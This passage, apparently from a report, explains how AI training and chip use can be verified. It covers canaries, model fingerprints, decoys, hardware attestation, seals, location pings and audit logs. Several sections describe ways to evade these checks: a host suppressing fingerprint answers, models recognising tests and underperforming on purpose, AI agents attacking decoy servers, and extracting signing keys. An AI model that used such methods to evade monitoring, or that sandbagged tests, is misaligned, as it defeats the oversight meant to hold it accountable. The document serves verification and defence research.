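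Neither filter helps against a developer who wants a better score. *Recent Advances in Large Langauge Model Benchmarks against Data Contamination* (2025) points out that markers work only if developers know about them and respond. A dishonest developer can delete the marker and still train on the questions, and the resulting model will not be able to recite it. Reciting a marker is therefore some evidence of contamination, but a model's failure to recite one is almost no evidence that it is clean.

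Leaving the marker in the prompt can also spoil the test by making it easy to recognise, since the string appears only in tests and in writing about them. *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026) lists recall of well-known benchmarks from training as one way models realise they are being tested, and warns that models that realise this may underperform on purpose. Testers can remove the marker first, but as the paper's title indicates, larger models rely more on context than on format, so they may recognise the test anyway.

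### Random sequences in training data

Carlini, Liu and colleagues (2018), in *The Secret Sharer*, devised a way to measure how strongly a model has memorised something. They added a sentence such as "The random number is 281265017" to the training data, with the nine digits chosen at random. After training, they calculated how likely the model considered that sentence and every other sentence of the same form, and ranked them from most to least likely. The canary's exposure is

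exposure = log₂ |R| − log₂ rank,

where |R| is the number of candidates. Nine digits give a billion candidates. If the planted number ranks first, its exposure is log₂(10⁹) − log₂(1), or about 30 bits, the maximum. At rank 1,000 it would be about 20 bits. A number that nobody planted usually lands somewhere in the middle, and the median exposure is 1 bit. In the experiment the planted number did come first. The model considered it about 15 times as likely as the runner-up, which differed by a single digit.

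An accuser can also use exposure to estimate how likely the result would be by chance. A sequence the model has never seen has about a 1 in 2ᵏ chance of reaching k bits, which is about 1 in 1,000 for 10 bits. This holds only if the accuser picked the sequence at random and can prove which one it was, for instance by depositing a sealed copy beforehand. Otherwise the accuser could search for a sequence that happens to have high exposure and claim to have planted it.

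Large training sets dilute canaries. Carlini and colleagues also tested Smart Compose, Google's tool for completing sentences in emails, which learned from billions of word sequences. A canary they inserted 10,000 times reached an exposure of only 10 bits, too low for anyone to extract it from the model, and very rare canaries left no trace. A much smaller translation model, trained on 100,000 pairs of sentences, memorised its canary completely after four insertions. An exposure of 10 bits would be decent evidence for a publisher who suspects unlicensed use, but the publisher would have to get thousands of copies into the training data. A developer who removes duplicate passages might delete nearly all of those copies without looking for canaries.

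A low exposure doesn't clear the developer either. *Unmasking the Secret Code* (2026) finds that a model's chance of memorising a secret depends on how easily it can infer the secret from the surrounding text. Two canaries can therefore give different results on the same model, and neither proves what happened to the real records around them. The accuser also needs the model's probabilities, which the operator of a hosted model can withhold.

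A related method may suit developers whose rivals train on their models' answers, as Anthropic accused MiniMax of doing. *Antidistillation Fingerprinting* (Xu and Robey, 2026) describes a way to spread the canary through ordinary answers instead of planting one recognisable string. The method makes the model more likely to choose words that, by a stand-in model's estimate, would leave the most detectable trace in any model later trained on the answer. In tests on mathematics, dialogue and code, this gave stronger detection than earlier fingerprints with little loss of quality, even when the researchers didn't know the design of the rival's model. A rival who expects the fingerprint has no string to delete, but might still weaken it by rewriting the answers or mixing in other models' answers.

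### Hidden behaviours in a model

A developer who suspects that someone is running a copy of its model usually can't inspect the weights, but can ask the model questions. A fingerprint is a secret question with an answer that no other model is likely to give. The developer can train its model to give that answer, or search for odd questions that already get a distinctive response.

Comparing models' behaviour has caught at least one copier. In 2024 the makers of Llama3-V withdrew it after outsiders showed that it derived from another model without credit. The same year, an anonymous user uploaded miqu-1-70b, which turned out to be an internal model that a company had shared privately with early users. *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente et al., 2025) cites both cases as reasons to want fingerprints, but its experiments suggest that fingerprints mainly catch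 people who make no effort to hide.

One paper tested ten fingerprinting schemes against a dishonest host who has the model's weights and knows how the scheme works, but doesn't know the secret questions. The host made every fingerprint check fail on eight of the schemes, 94% of checks fail on the ninth, and 65% fail on the tenth, while keeping the model useful to customers.

The simplest method changes how each answer begins. Suppose the secret question asks for the capital of France and the developer expects an answer that starts with "Paris". The host can make the model skip its two most likely first words, "Paris" and "paris", and start with the third, "The". The answer may still name the right city later, but a check of only the first word will fail. If the developer looks for "Paris" anywhere in the answer, the host has to suppress more words, which gives customers worse answers. But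 a model tends to assign unusually high probability to an answer it was trained to recite, so the host can limit the suppression to answers with suspiciously high probability. Other schemes use near-gibberish as their questions, which the host can filter out because customers rarely write that way.

Proving a theft in court can also make the fingerprint useless for later cases, because the developer has to reveal the question and answer. *iSeal* (2025) notes that a thief can pass them to another thief, who trains the model to forget them before the next lawsuit. To prevent this, it ties the fingerprint to a secret kept outside the model. A developer could also plant many pairs and reveal one at a time, though that wouldn't help against a host whose filter suppresses them all.

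### Decoys on a network

Decoys have a longer history than the other canaries. *PHANTOM* (2026) credits the security researcher Lance Spitzner with sorting them into fake user accounts, files, database records and credentials. Juels and Rivest later introduced honeywords, which are false passwords that a server stores alongside the real one. If an account has one real password and nine honeywords, a thief who steals the list and can't tell which password is real has a 90% chance of setting off an alarm at the first login, even if the thief knows that the server uses honeywords.

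*Getting Agents to tell on themselves* (2026), by the commercial canary maker Thinkst, argues that decoys also work because they exploit what the intruder came for. Someone who wants access to a company's cloud account can hardly ignore a key to it. An intruder who avoided every suspicious key would also miss some real ones.

The best evidence on intruders who expect decoys comes from the Tularosa study. *Examining the Efficacy of Decoy-based and Psychological Cyber Deception* (Ferguson-Walter, Major and colleagues, 2021) analysed 123 of the study's 139 participants, all professional red-teamers. Each spent a day working alone on a copy of the same simulated company network, with instructions to find out as much as possible without compromising later operations. The network had 50 real machines and, for about half the participants, 50 decoys, which answered scans much like real machines but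 on which every attack failed. The researchers warned some participants in each half that "There may be deception on the network." Participants were randomly assigned to the four groups, so the groups can be compared fairly.

| | No decoys, no warning | No decoys, warning | Decoys, no warning | Decoys and warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Participants | 35 | 28 | 30 | 30 |
| Successful attacks reported, on average | 8.4 | 4.8 | 2.3 | 1.9 |
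| Alerts for one well-known attack on real machines, on average | 3.9 | 3.8 | 2.9 | 0.9 |
| Participants who copied valuable files | 9 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| Minutes to first decoy alert, on average | – | – | 20.6 | 11.7 |
| Decoy alerts, on average | – | – | 12,090 | 19,668 |
| Participants who tried to log in to a decoy | – | – | 22 | 11 |

Decoys hindered the participants who faced them. These participants aimed commands at about 23 real machines on average, compared with 32 for the others, and 52% of their commands that included a machine's address used a decoy's. The difference in stolen files was not quite statistically significant (p = 0.055). Every participant who faced decoys set off a decoy alert before reporting a successful attack on a real machine.

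The warning didn't help participants avoid the decoys. Warned participants set off their first alert sooner and caused more alerts in total, apparently because some went looking for the deception. They were less likely to try logging in to a decoy, but they made less progress against the real machines. Only one participant correctly identified any decoys, and that person also mistook several real machines for fakes. Participants without a warning tended to blame themselves or their tools, and kept repeating attacks that couldn't work. Where there were no decoys, the warning had no statistically significant effect, although a few people blamed their failures on deception that didn't exist.

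The numbers of decoys explain much of the detection. A participant who picked three machines at random from the 100 would have hit at least one decoy with a probability of

1 − (50/100 × 49/99 × 48/98) ≈ 88%.

Intruders often start by scanning the whole network, which would touch all 50 decoys. If only five of 55 machines were decoys, an intruder who picked three machines at random would hit at least one decoy 25% of the time. A company that wants similar results therefore needs many decoys, or has to put them where intruders are likely to go. An intruder who uses a stolen password to go straight to one known machine might not touch any decoys.

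The study probably overstates how careless a real intruder would be. Participants had one day for work that most said usually takes longer, often a week or more, and nothing happened to them if they set off an alarm. Ferguson-Walter and colleagues also made many comparisons and left out most of the non-significant ones, so some of the smaller effects may be due to chance. The warning was vague, and the researchers expect that the decoys would be less effective if it named the product or the part of the network containing them. But these decoys were crude, and commercial ones that let an intruder seem to succeed would be harder to recognise.

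### Decoys that caught AI agents

AI agents now break into networks too, and decoys can fool them. In December 2026, Amazon's cloud division described an agent that attacked one of its decoy servers. *AWS Caught an AI Agent Running a 94-Step Hack in 12.7 Minutes* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the decoy offered tools that seemed to hand out cloud credentials. The agent chose the right tool within 348 milliseconds of reading the descriptions, and within ten seconds it had tested the fake credentials. *Un agent IA a tenté de pirater un faux serveur d'AWS* (Boero, 2026) reports that attempted attacks on AI systems recorded by Amazon's decoys rose by about 800% in six months. Such records can't show how many agents recognised a decoy and left, and *Say Shibboleth* (2026) cites work in which attacking agents skip machines they suspect are decoys.

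In controlled experiments, researchers can count the agents that escape detection. Ghifiardi (2026), in *Optional Traps*, instructed small AI models to steal records that required a secret key. In the first trials, a debugging page had leaked the real key, and the decoys were elsewhere. The agent found the real key and took the records in six requests, without touching a decoy.

Ghifiardi then put a fake key where the real one had been. In 19 of 20 sessions, the agent used it and the system cut the agent off. No agent got the records, but neither did any agent in 20 other sessions where Ghifiardi removed the leaked key and planted nothing. The decoy therefore helped detect violations but did not measurably help prevent them. With only 20 sessions, the agents' true success rate at getting the records could still be as high as 16%, and larger models may be harder to fool.

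Tests of stronger models come mostly from companies that sell decoys. Tracebit's *Making attacking agents pay* (2026) describes 773 attacks by seven models on a cloud account that already contained ordinary canaries. The models still reached at least one objective in 70 of 71 runs, but canaries are meant to raise an alarm. In an earlier Tracebit benchmark, in 95.9% of the runs that ended in a compromise, canaries raised an alarm before the attack succeeded.

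The company then added nine kinds of trap, such as files that took a long time to decrypt and held nothing useful. With all nine in place, the models reached an objective in 13 of 70 runs, and four of the models never reached one. OpenAI's Astra still succeeded in eight of ten runs, though it took about nine times as long. Tracebit says that more capable models are harder to deceive, and it expects its own research to end up in their training data.

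One trap exploited the intruder's fear of canaries with a fake security report that labelled the real targets as canaries. Four models reached an objective in 39 of 40 runs before researchers planted the report, but in only two of 40 afterwards. Some stopped early while exploitable targets were still available. Tracebit also found that telling a model that deception might be present could sharply reduce full compromises, whereas the warning alone had no clear effect on people in the Tularosa study. A model that learned to distrust such reports would escape this trap, but it would then have to work out which targets are real.

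That ability helps an intruder less when decoys are more common. Suppose an intruder can spot 80% of decoys but also mistakenly rejects 20% of real credentials. If half the credentials on a network are decoys, a credential that passes the intruder's check is a decoy 20% of the time. If 90% are decoys, that figure rises to 69%. A defender can therefore make up for imperfect decoys by adding more, as long as the extra decoys don't confuse the people and programs that belong on the network.

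That confusion is a bigger risk now that companies use AI agents for ordinary work. In one of Ghifiardi's trials, a legitimate agent had the correct key in its instructions but instead used a fake one it found on a debugging page, and lost its access. An employee would have little reason to try a key found there. Ghifiardi recommends treating the use of bait as strong but not conclusive evidence, and responding with something easy to reverse, such as a 15-minute block.

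## Whether attestation can be trusted when the device's owner is the violator

Canaries work poorly on a machine that the violator controls. Attestation is meant for such machines, because the owner can't forge a chip's signed statement without its secret key. The statement's value depends on how hard that key is to steal for someone who can open the server. In 2025, researchers stole such keys from current server processors with equipment that cost less than $1,000. Attestation alone is therefore good evidence when the suspected violator is a hacker or other outsider, but weak evidence when it is the owner. Enclosures and random inspections can make up for much of this weakness when a violation requires thousands of chips.

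### How a device proves what it is running

Attestation relies on a hash function, which turns a file of any size into a short number. Changing one character of the file gives a completely different number, and nobody knows a practical way to find a second file with the same one. The device and the verifier then go through five steps:

1. When the device starts, a small built-in program hashes the next program before running it. That program hashes the one after it, and so on up to the AI software.
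2. The device adds each hash to a register, a small piece of memory that software can't simply overwrite.
3. The verifier, such as a customer or regulator, sends the device a fresh random number.
4. The chip signs the register's value and the random number with its secret key.
5. The verifier checks the signature and the certificates that link the chip's key to its manufacturer, then compares the register with the value that approved software would produce.

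The rule for updating the register is

R_new = H(R_old ‖ H(c)),

where c is the component the device is about to run, H is the hash function, and ‖ means joining two numbers end to end. The final value depends on every component and on their order. Malicious software can't restore the approved value after the device has recorded its hash, because it would have to find an input that happens to produce that value. The random number stops an owner from replaying a statement that the device signed before someone changed the software.

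Attestation depends on the first programs a device runs, because a corrupted one could record whatever hashes its author chose. Many devices therefore will not start if their firmware (low-level built-in software) lacks the manufacturer's signature. Petrie and Aarne describe a common way around this check, in which a violator replaces the firmware and disturbs the chip's voltage at the exact moment it checks the signature. On an unprotected device, the check then passes by mistake. Designers can make the chip repeat the check several times, so that a single disturbance isn't enough.

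A valid statement shows that a genuine chip loaded particular software, but not that the software is free of bugs or that a model trained with it is safe. An approved training program will run on forbidden data unless something checks the data. The company EQTY Lab is developing one remedy, in which keys in the processor and AI chip sign a record of the starting software and a temporary key. The temporary key then signs any code or data loaded later. An auditor who receives the full logs can check what went into the model. Software could also check the logs automatically and sign a certificate of compliance, so the developer doesn't have to reveal the details.

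Attestation also gives no information about machines the owner leaves out. A company could provide perfect statements for 10,000 chips while training a secret model on another 10,000. An inspector therefore needs a reliable list of the company's chips as well as the statements.

### Private cloud services and confidential chips

Companies already use attestation to protect their customers' data. Apple's Private Cloud Compute, introduced in 2024, handles AI requests that are too demanding for a phone. The phone encrypts each request so that only servers running software listed in a public log can read it, and outside researchers can examine that software. The phone is the verifier, and the possible violator is Apple, which runs the servers. Apple also designs the servers' chips, so customers still have to trust its manufacturing.

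Other services rely on trusted execution environments, protected areas of a processor that keep data encrypted in memory and can attest to the code inside them. Intel and AMD build them into server processors, and Nvidia offers a version for AI chips called Confidential Computing. According to Petrie and Aarne, Nvidia's version was an early release in April 2025 and covered only a single server, whereas training a leading model takes thousands of chips. Nvidia also didn't claim that the release could withstand sophisticated physical tampering.

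### Stealing the signing key

Three attacks from autumn 2025 used an interposer, a small circuit board that fits between a processor and its memory module. The processor encrypts the data it sends to memory, but someone with physical access to the server can record or redirect the traffic.

Researchers at KU Leuven and other universities built the Battering RAM interposer for about $50. It did nothing while the computer started and checked its memory, then secretly redirected reads and writes to other locations. The researchers could read and alter protected data on Intel processors, and could get a virtual machine (a simulated computer) with a backdoor inside to pass attestation on AMD processors.

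WireTap, by researchers at Georgia Tech and Purdue University, only recorded the traffic. Its equipment cost less than $1,000. It took advantage of the fact that the processor always encrypts the same data at the same address in the same way, so an observer can recognise values that repeat. The researchers watched an Intel processor sign an attestation and worked out the one-time secret number k behind the signature. This is enough to reveal the permanent key, because the signature satisfies

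s = (z + r · d)/k,

where d is the secret key, z is the hash of the message, and r and s are the two published parts of the signature. The arithmetic uses remainders after division by a fixed prime number. Someone who knows k can rearrange the equation to get

d = (s · k − z)/r.

One signature is therefore enough.

TEE.fail, by a team from the same two universities and the company Synkhronix, extended the method to DDR5, the current type of server memory. The team extracted keys from Intel's and AMD's newer trusted execution environments, again for less than $1,000. An owner with such a key can forge attestations that pass every check. The team also used forged attestations from the main processor to undermine Nvidia's Confidential Computing, which relies on that processor.

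Intel and AMD replied that these products aren't designed to resist physical attacks of this kind. That limit is reasonable for a cloud customer who mainly fears hackers or other customers, but it is a serious gap for a regulator, because the company under inspection has the servers, the administrator passwords and as much time as it needs.

Encryption that varies each time data is written, together with a check that memory returns the most recent data, would stop such attacks. Intel's early trusted execution environments had both for a small area of memory, but Intel dropped them in its server processors to protect much larger areas at high speed. Verifiers can also make a stolen key less useful by tying every key to one registered chip and investigating when that chip reports more work than it could have done or seems to be in two places. This doesn't help if the owner uses the key only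 to disguise what that one chip is doing.

Before these attacks, Petrie and Aarne thought attestation based on trusted execution environments might be secure enough for domestic regulation, where a major effort to break it would be hard to hide. The attacks weaken that argument because a few people can now break it with cheap equipment. To cheat, a company would still have to keep those people quiet and use the stolen keys at scale. For verification between states, Petrie and Aarne would add tamper-evident hardware, independent sensors and intelligence agencies that look for attempts to cheat.

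### Three kinds of enclosure

An interposer works only if someone can reach the wires between the processor and its memory. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) proposes a design called a flexHEG, which seals an AI chip, all its memory and a small "guarantee processor" inside one enclosure. The guarantee processor monitors the data going in and out and signs claims about it. For example, it could certify that a training run stayed below a computing limit without revealing the exact amount of computing used.

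The enclosure could detect tampering in three ways:

| Type of enclosure | What happens when someone opens it | Main advantage | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tamper-evident | It shows damage that an inspector can see | Simple to build, and probably needs no battery | Useless unless someone inspects it |
| Tamper-responsive | Sensors make the device erase its keys or destroy the chip | Works without an inspector | Needs constant power and can go off by mistake |
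| Based on a physically unclonable function (PUF) | The device can no longer recreate its secret key | Protects the key even when the power is off | Takes seconds to check, which may be too slow |

A physical unclonable function (PUF) uses tiny manufacturing differences as a fingerprint. For example, a fine conductive mesh in the enclosure's walls has electrical properties that no other mesh quite matches. The device measures them each time it starts and calculates its secret key from the result, so it doesn't have to store the key. Drilling through the wall changes the measurements, so the device calculates the wrong key and can no longer sign attestations or decrypt its data. O'Gara and colleagues suggest that once the device has its key, it could use the same sensors to monitor continuously for tampering and erase the key if it detects any. This would protect the device while it is off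 and let it respond quickly while it is on.

A PUF is less suited to stopping an owner from using an opened chip. To prevent that use, the PUF's key has to unlock something the chip can't work without, such as its firmware. Petrie and Aarne point out that a violator needs only one unencrypted copy of the firmware to make every opened chip work again, and that a single rogue employee of the manufacturer could leak it. The key is also briefly exposed inside the device each time it is used, and a violator might read it with a fine probe or a laser. Designers can try to place the wiring so that nobody can reach it without first destroying the PUF.

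Tamper-responsive enclosures can detect tampering by measuring a mesh, or by sending radio waves around the inside and checking whether the reflections change. The right response depends on what the enclosure protects. To keep model weights secret, the device can erase its data and keys. It should also stop sending a regular "all OK" signal, so that the owner of the data knows to investigate. To enforce a promise about future use, the device has to disable the chip. It could discharge a large capacitor through critical parts, a mechanism engineers can add to existing designs, or alter thousands of tiny fuses, which have to be built into the chip from the start.

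Petrie and Aarne consider tamper evidence sufficient when inspectors can examine the chips and don't have to prevent misuse immediately. Erasing only the signing key is a compromise between leaving evidence and disabling the chip, because the owner can still use the chip but can't produce new attestations. An inspector will notice the missing attestations, which deters an owner who wants to hide a violation but doesn't stop one who no longer cares about inspections.

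The heat that AI chips produce makes any enclosure harder to build. An Nvidia B200 gives off up to 1,200 watts, so air or liquid has to carry heat through the wall without leaving a path for tools. Larger enclosures are easier to design but more likely to need repairs. If each chip has a 5% chance of needing a repair in a given year, the chance that someone will have to open the enclosure that year is 34% for eight chips (1 − 0.95⁸) and more than 97% for 72. Operators could include spare chips and leave broken ones in place, but this works poorly in networks where one dead chip disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

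Nobody knows how much a determined state would have to spend to defeat each enclosure. Petrie and Aarne counted four devices on sale with the highest rating under FIPS 140, the US standard for security modules. They found no public report of anyone breaking these devices, although someone broke an older IBM model. The makers publish little about how the protection works. Petrie and Aarne think states can probably defeat the best current enclosures. The four devices also protect chips that are much smaller and run much cooler than the ones that train AI.

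### What imperfect seals do to random inspections

A tamper-evident seal is cheaper than any of these electronics, but many seals are easy to defeat. The physicist Roger Johnston led teams at the US national laboratories Los Alamos and Argonne that tested 244 kinds of seal. One practised person with simple tools could usually open and restore a seal within minutes without leaving signs an ordinary inspection would find. Some of the weak seals were electronic or expensive. The teams also found that inspectors did much better when they knew how people attacked the seal they were checking.

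Petrie and Aarne accept that people can beat older seals but think it would be difficult to do so undetected on a large share of the chips in a data centre. Whether they are right depends on how inspectors fail. If a share f of the enclosures have been opened, and inspectors recognise an opened one with probability d, then n random inspections find at least one with probability

1 − (1 − f · d)ⁿ.

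If 1% of enclosures have been opened, the 300 inspections in the earlier treaty example have a 95% chance of finding at least one of them, provided that inspectors never miss a broken seal. If they miss half of the broken seals, the chance falls to 78%. Inspectors can make up for this by checking more chips, and doubling the number of inspections to about 600 brings the chance back to 95%.

This holds only if misses are independent. If there is a 50% chance that the violator can restore seals perfectly, 300 inspections succeed only about 48% of the time, and no number of inspections can raise that above 50%. Johnston's results make this the more serious possibility, because someone who learns to restore one seal can repeat the method on thousands of the same type. Using two unrelated seals on each enclosure, or adding cameras, therefore helps more than checking the same seal more often.

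Inspectors also mistake innocent damage for tampering. If 1% of intact seals look broken, 300 inspections will produce about three false alarms. If 1% of the enclosures have been opened and inspectors miss half of those, they will find one or two real cases. About two-thirds of the seals that look broken would then be intact. An inspector needs a second test, such as an X-ray or a laboratory examination of the chip, before accusing anyone.

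The number of chips that a violator has to open matters even more. If stealing one key were enough, inspecting 300 chips in a fleet of 100,000 would find the opened enclosure only 0.3% of the time. Sampling is therefore a good way to catch large secret training runs, but keys need stronger protection because a violator may have to steal only one.

### Checking training runs by sampling chips

In 2023, the researcher Yonadav Shavit proposed a way to check whether a company or state has trained a model that breaks an agreed rule. Most of the checking happens after training, on a small random sample of chips:

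1. At random moments, each chip records a hash of the model weights in its memory, and keeps the hash where the owner can't change it.
2. The developer keeps a full record of each training run, including the data, the code and copies of the weights from various stages.
3. Inspectors pick chips at random and collect their hashes.
4. For each hash, the developer has to produce matching weights and show which declared run they came from.
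5. Inspectors repeat short parts of the run to check that the code and data really lead from one set of weights to the next.

The hashes alone reveal nothing about a model, but they stop the developer from later changing its account of what a chip was doing. If a sampled chip took part in a secret run, the developer has no weights from a legitimate run that match the chip's hash, so it has to declare the secret run or admit that it can't explain the chip's activity.

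Suppose a state has 100,000 chips and uses 5,000 of them for a secret month-long run. Each chip records one hash a month on average, at random times, so about 63% of the chips in the run (1 − e⁻¹) record at least one. The chance that a randomly chosen chip contains evidence is then 0.05 × 0.63, or about 3.2%. Inspectors who check 100 chips at random would find evidence of the run about 96% of the time.

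The state can't avoid detection by training faster. With 50,000 chips, the same amount of computing takes only three days, and each chip has just a 9.5% chance of recording a hash. But ten times as many chips are involved, so a randomly chosen chip has about a 4.8% chance of containing evidence, and inspecting 100 chips gives a 99% chance of catching the run. The chance of detection depends mainly on the total amount of computing, which is also what makes a large training run dangerous.

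The scheme fails if the owner can switch off the recording or alter the hashes, so it still needs protected firmware and enclosures that are hard to open unnoticed. The sample is small enough for inspectors to take chips to a laboratory, which would be impractical for a whole data centre. Privacy is harder to protect. Petrie and Aarne consider this kind of auditing suitable when the developer can share detailed information about its work. Rival states would be reluctant to share that information, so they would need either a facility that both trust or automatic checks inside the chips.

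Shavit's method also covers only chips that inspectors know about. The 100 inspections in the example would find nothing if the state ran its secret project on 5,000 smuggled chips in an undeclared building. Inspectors therefore need to know where the world's AI chips are and who owns them.

### How to check where a chip is

A chip can help prove its location by answering a message quickly. O'Gara and colleagues describe a system in which landmark servers at known locations each send the chip a random challenge. The chip signs a reply, and the server measures how long the reply took to arrive. Because no signal travels faster than light, the delay sets a maximum distance between the chip and the server. Measurements from several landmarks can narrow down where the chip is.

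For example, if a landmark in Singapore gets a reply within 10 milliseconds, the chip is at most 1,500 km away, since light covers about 300 km per millisecond and the signal has to travel both ways. The Chinese mainland is more than 2,000 km from Singapore, so the chip can't be there. A reply that takes 20 milliseconds doesn't rule out the mainland, because it allows a distance of up to 3,000 km.

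Real signals travel slower than the speed-of-light limit, because light covers only about 200 km per millisecond in optical fibre and internet traffic often takes indirect routes. A regulator can estimate a chip's location more precisely by assuming typical internet speeds, but a violator with a private fibre line can then make the chip look closer than it is. If the regulator assumes that signals cover 100 km per millisecond, a chip 1,600 km away on a direct fibre line appears to be 800 km away. Using the speed-of-light limit instead prevents this, but it requires many landmarks to be useful. A violator can easily delay a reply, but that only makes the chip look farther away, and the regulator can treat a chip as suspect if its reply times don't rule out a forbidden location.

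Even a location check based on the speed-of-light limit fails if someone steals the chip's key. A smuggler who copies the key to a device in Singapore can have that device answer every challenge while the chip runs in China. The 2025 attacks took keys from server processors, not from Nvidia's AI chips, but they show why a location check can't be more secure than the protection around the key.

*Tracking AI Chips*, a September 2026 report from CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, compares such signals with video inspections, mail-in inspections and inventory software. It favours the signals, known as pings, with physical inspections to follow up suspicious results. Pings become cheaper than inspections as the number of chips grows. CSET wants a certified third party to run the servers, to avoid conflicts of interest. It also wants one organisation to be responsible for knowing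 where each chip should be, even after several resales. It expects the system to produce leads and raise smugglers' costs, but warns that the system's shortcomings have received too little attention.

### American law and the smuggling hearing

The United States restricts exports of advanced AI chips to China, and Congress is considering the Chip Security Act, introduced in May 2025, which would require location checks. Newsroom America's *Nvidia Privately Told Lawmaker Chip Tracking Is Feasible, Despite Industry Group's Doubts* (2026) reports that the draft allows these checks to be done through facility inspections, statements by companies or pings. The Semiconductor Industry Association, to which Nvidia belongs, called the tracking requirements "new, untested, and potentially infeasible". But Bill Foster, a congressman cosponsoring the bill, said Nvidia's representatives told him privately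 that the company could do the tracking.

These options differ greatly as evidence. A statement by a company that smuggles chips is weak evidence, while a ping with a protected key is hard to fake from far away. In *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act*, Rehman (2026) criticises the version that a House committee passed in March 2026 for requiring only "periodic" inspections, even if the Commerce Department chooses inspections. An owner who knows the date can move chips back in time for the visit. The objection is sound, because the sampling calculations also depend on surprise, but the department could still choose random dates. The bill gives the department up to a year after enactment to impose the requirement. In November, negotiators were considering adding the bill to the annual defence act, and in early December it was still before Congress.

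Stanciuc (2026), in *Nvidia export compliance push aims to ‘protect American technology’*, reports that Nvidia will require cloud firms outside the United States that rent out its chips to use Fleet Intelligence, a tool that lets them prove each chip's identity and location. The tool already covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips and supplies records for Commerce Department audits. However, Nvidia profits from the sales it is checking, which is the kind of conflict of interest that CSET's third party would avoid.

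Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, testified before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December 2026, three days after that announcement. Mollman's *Jensen Huang meets Senate scrutiny over AI and national security* (2026) reports that Huang admitted that people were smuggling computers with Nvidia chips into China, but maintained that the company had complied with export controls. The Korea Times' *Jensen Huang acknowledges Nvidia chip smuggling in bruising Senate hearing* (2026) reports that he blamed a long resale chain, saying the chips went astray with "our customers' customers' customer". Checks on the first buyer would miss a chip diverted after resale, but a ping could still reveal that it had moved.

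Huang also described inspections of chips sold to Megaspeed, a Singapore company. Computers often stayed in their boxes for weeks or months before anyone set them up, and Nvidia got the impression that Megaspeed didn't want it to look in all the boxes. Nvidia's top lawyer then put the company on a no-sale list. Nvidia says it has found no proof that Megaspeed smuggled chips, and Nvidia and the Justice Department are still investigating.

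A chip in storage can't answer a ping, so a missing reply could mean either that the chip is still in its box or that it is running in China without a connection to the landmarks. Regulators could set a deadline for each chip's first reply and send inspectors if none arrives. If the owner refuses to open the boxes, regulators can stop further sales without proving where the chips went. This works against a buyer who wants more chips, but not against one who already has enough.

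Even a perfect location check would miss remote use of chips, which was one of the senators' concerns. In *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee* (Hendrix, 2026), the committee's chairman, Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers use advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand. Those chips would pass every ping and seal inspection because they are where their owners say they are. To detect such use, the cloud company has to know who its customers are and record what they run.

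## Whether audit trails are hard to alter and get read

A cloud company's record of what its customers ran is good evidence only if the company can't secretly change it later and somebody reads it. Cryptographers have largely solved the first problem. If a log is well designed, anyone who kept one short number from an earlier date can check whether the operator has since rewritten an entry. But this check can't detect events that were never recorded, and tampering goes unnoticed until someone runs it. Auditors may also have a reason to be lenient, especially if the company they inspect pays them.

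### From a hash chain to a tree

The simplest tamper-evident log is a hash chain, which works like the register in an attesting chip. Each new entry updates a running hash, and the operator periodically signs the latest hash and gives it to outsiders. If the operator later changes entry 400, the hashes for that entry and every later one change too, so the log no longer produces the hash the outsiders hold. The operator can recalculate the chain to make it internally consistent, but can't alter the outsiders' copies.

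Checking an entry in a hash chain is slow because it means recalculating every step from that entry to the signed hash. In a log of a million entries, this takes half a million hashes on average, or 16 megabytes at 32 bytes each. *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging* (Crosby and Wallach, 2009) avoids this by arranging the hashes as a Merkle tree. With eight entries, the operator hashes each one, then hashes the results in pairs to get four hashes, then two, then a single hash called the root. The operator then signs the root, which would change if any entry were changed.

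An inclusion proof shows that a particular entry is in the log. To check entry 3, an auditor needs the entry itself and three hashes from the operator: one for entry 4, one for the pair 1–2, and one for entries 5–8. The auditor then works up the tree:

1. Hash entry 3 and combine the result with the hash of entry 4, which gives the hash for the pair 3–4.
2. Combine that with the hash for the pair 1–2, which gives the hash for entries 1–4.
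3. Combine that with the hash for entries 5–8, and compare the result with the signed root.

Doubling the size of the log adds one hash to the proof. A tree with 20 levels of pairing can hold 2²⁰, or 1,048,576, entries, so the proof for a log of a million entries needs 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. For a log of 80 million events, Crosby and Wallach compare an 800-megabyte proof from a hash chain with a three-kilobyte proof from their prototype.

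A consistency proof shows that the operator has only added entries since an earlier date. Suppose the log had three entries yesterday and has seven today. The operator supplies five hashes: those of the pair 1–2, entry 3, entry 4, the pair 5–6, and entry 7. The auditor uses the first two to reproduce yesterday's root and all five to reproduce today's. If the operator had changed entry 2 overnight, it couldn't find hashes that produced both roots. The auditor can check this without reading the entries or guessing which one changed.

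Crosby and Wallach's prototype recorded 1,750 events per second on one processor core, or about 150 million a day, so expense is unlikely to stop an AI company from using a tamper-evident log like it. Their design also lets an operator delete old entries under an agreed rule and prove that it deleted nothing else. That would suit a developer that discards users' conversations after 30 days to protect privacy.

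### Different logs for different readers

An operator can get around these checks by keeping two logs. Suppose an AI company shows its board the real log and shows a regulator a version that leaves out a forbidden training run. Each log is consistent with itself, so every inclusion and consistency proof passes. This is called a split-view attack, and the board and the regulator can discover it only by comparing the roots they received.

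Crosby and Wallach suggest that auditors share signed roots with one another, or that the operator publish each root where everyone will see the same one. Two different signed roots for the same number of entries are proof of cheating that anyone can check, like the certificates in Asharov and Orlandi's protocol.

A board and a regulator may rarely check that they have been shown the same log, so some systems use independent witnesses to check routinely. A witness is an organisation that signs each new root after checking that it is consistent with the last root it signed. Readers accept a root only if enough witnesses have signed it. Suppose there are ten witnesses and readers require seven signatures. An operator with two versions of the log needs 14 signatures, so at least four witnesses would have to sign both versions, which an honest witness won't do. If readers required all ten signatures,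 the operator would need every witness to cheat, but a single broken server could stop readers from accepting any new root.

The arithmetic holds only if the witnesses are independent. Ten contractors who depend on the same AI company for most of their income might all sign whatever the company sends them.

### Events that nobody recorded

Suppose a company runs 1,000 training jobs and logs 999. The log still has a valid root and every proof passes, because nobody altered an entry. The witnesses sign it too, since they see only what the company submitted. Crosby and Wallach have to assume that whoever submits an entry does so correctly, and they guarantee only that nobody can later hide or change it without detection.

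How easily an AI company can leave something out depends on where software makes the record:

| Where software makes the record | What the record contains | Who could leave something out |
|---|---|---|
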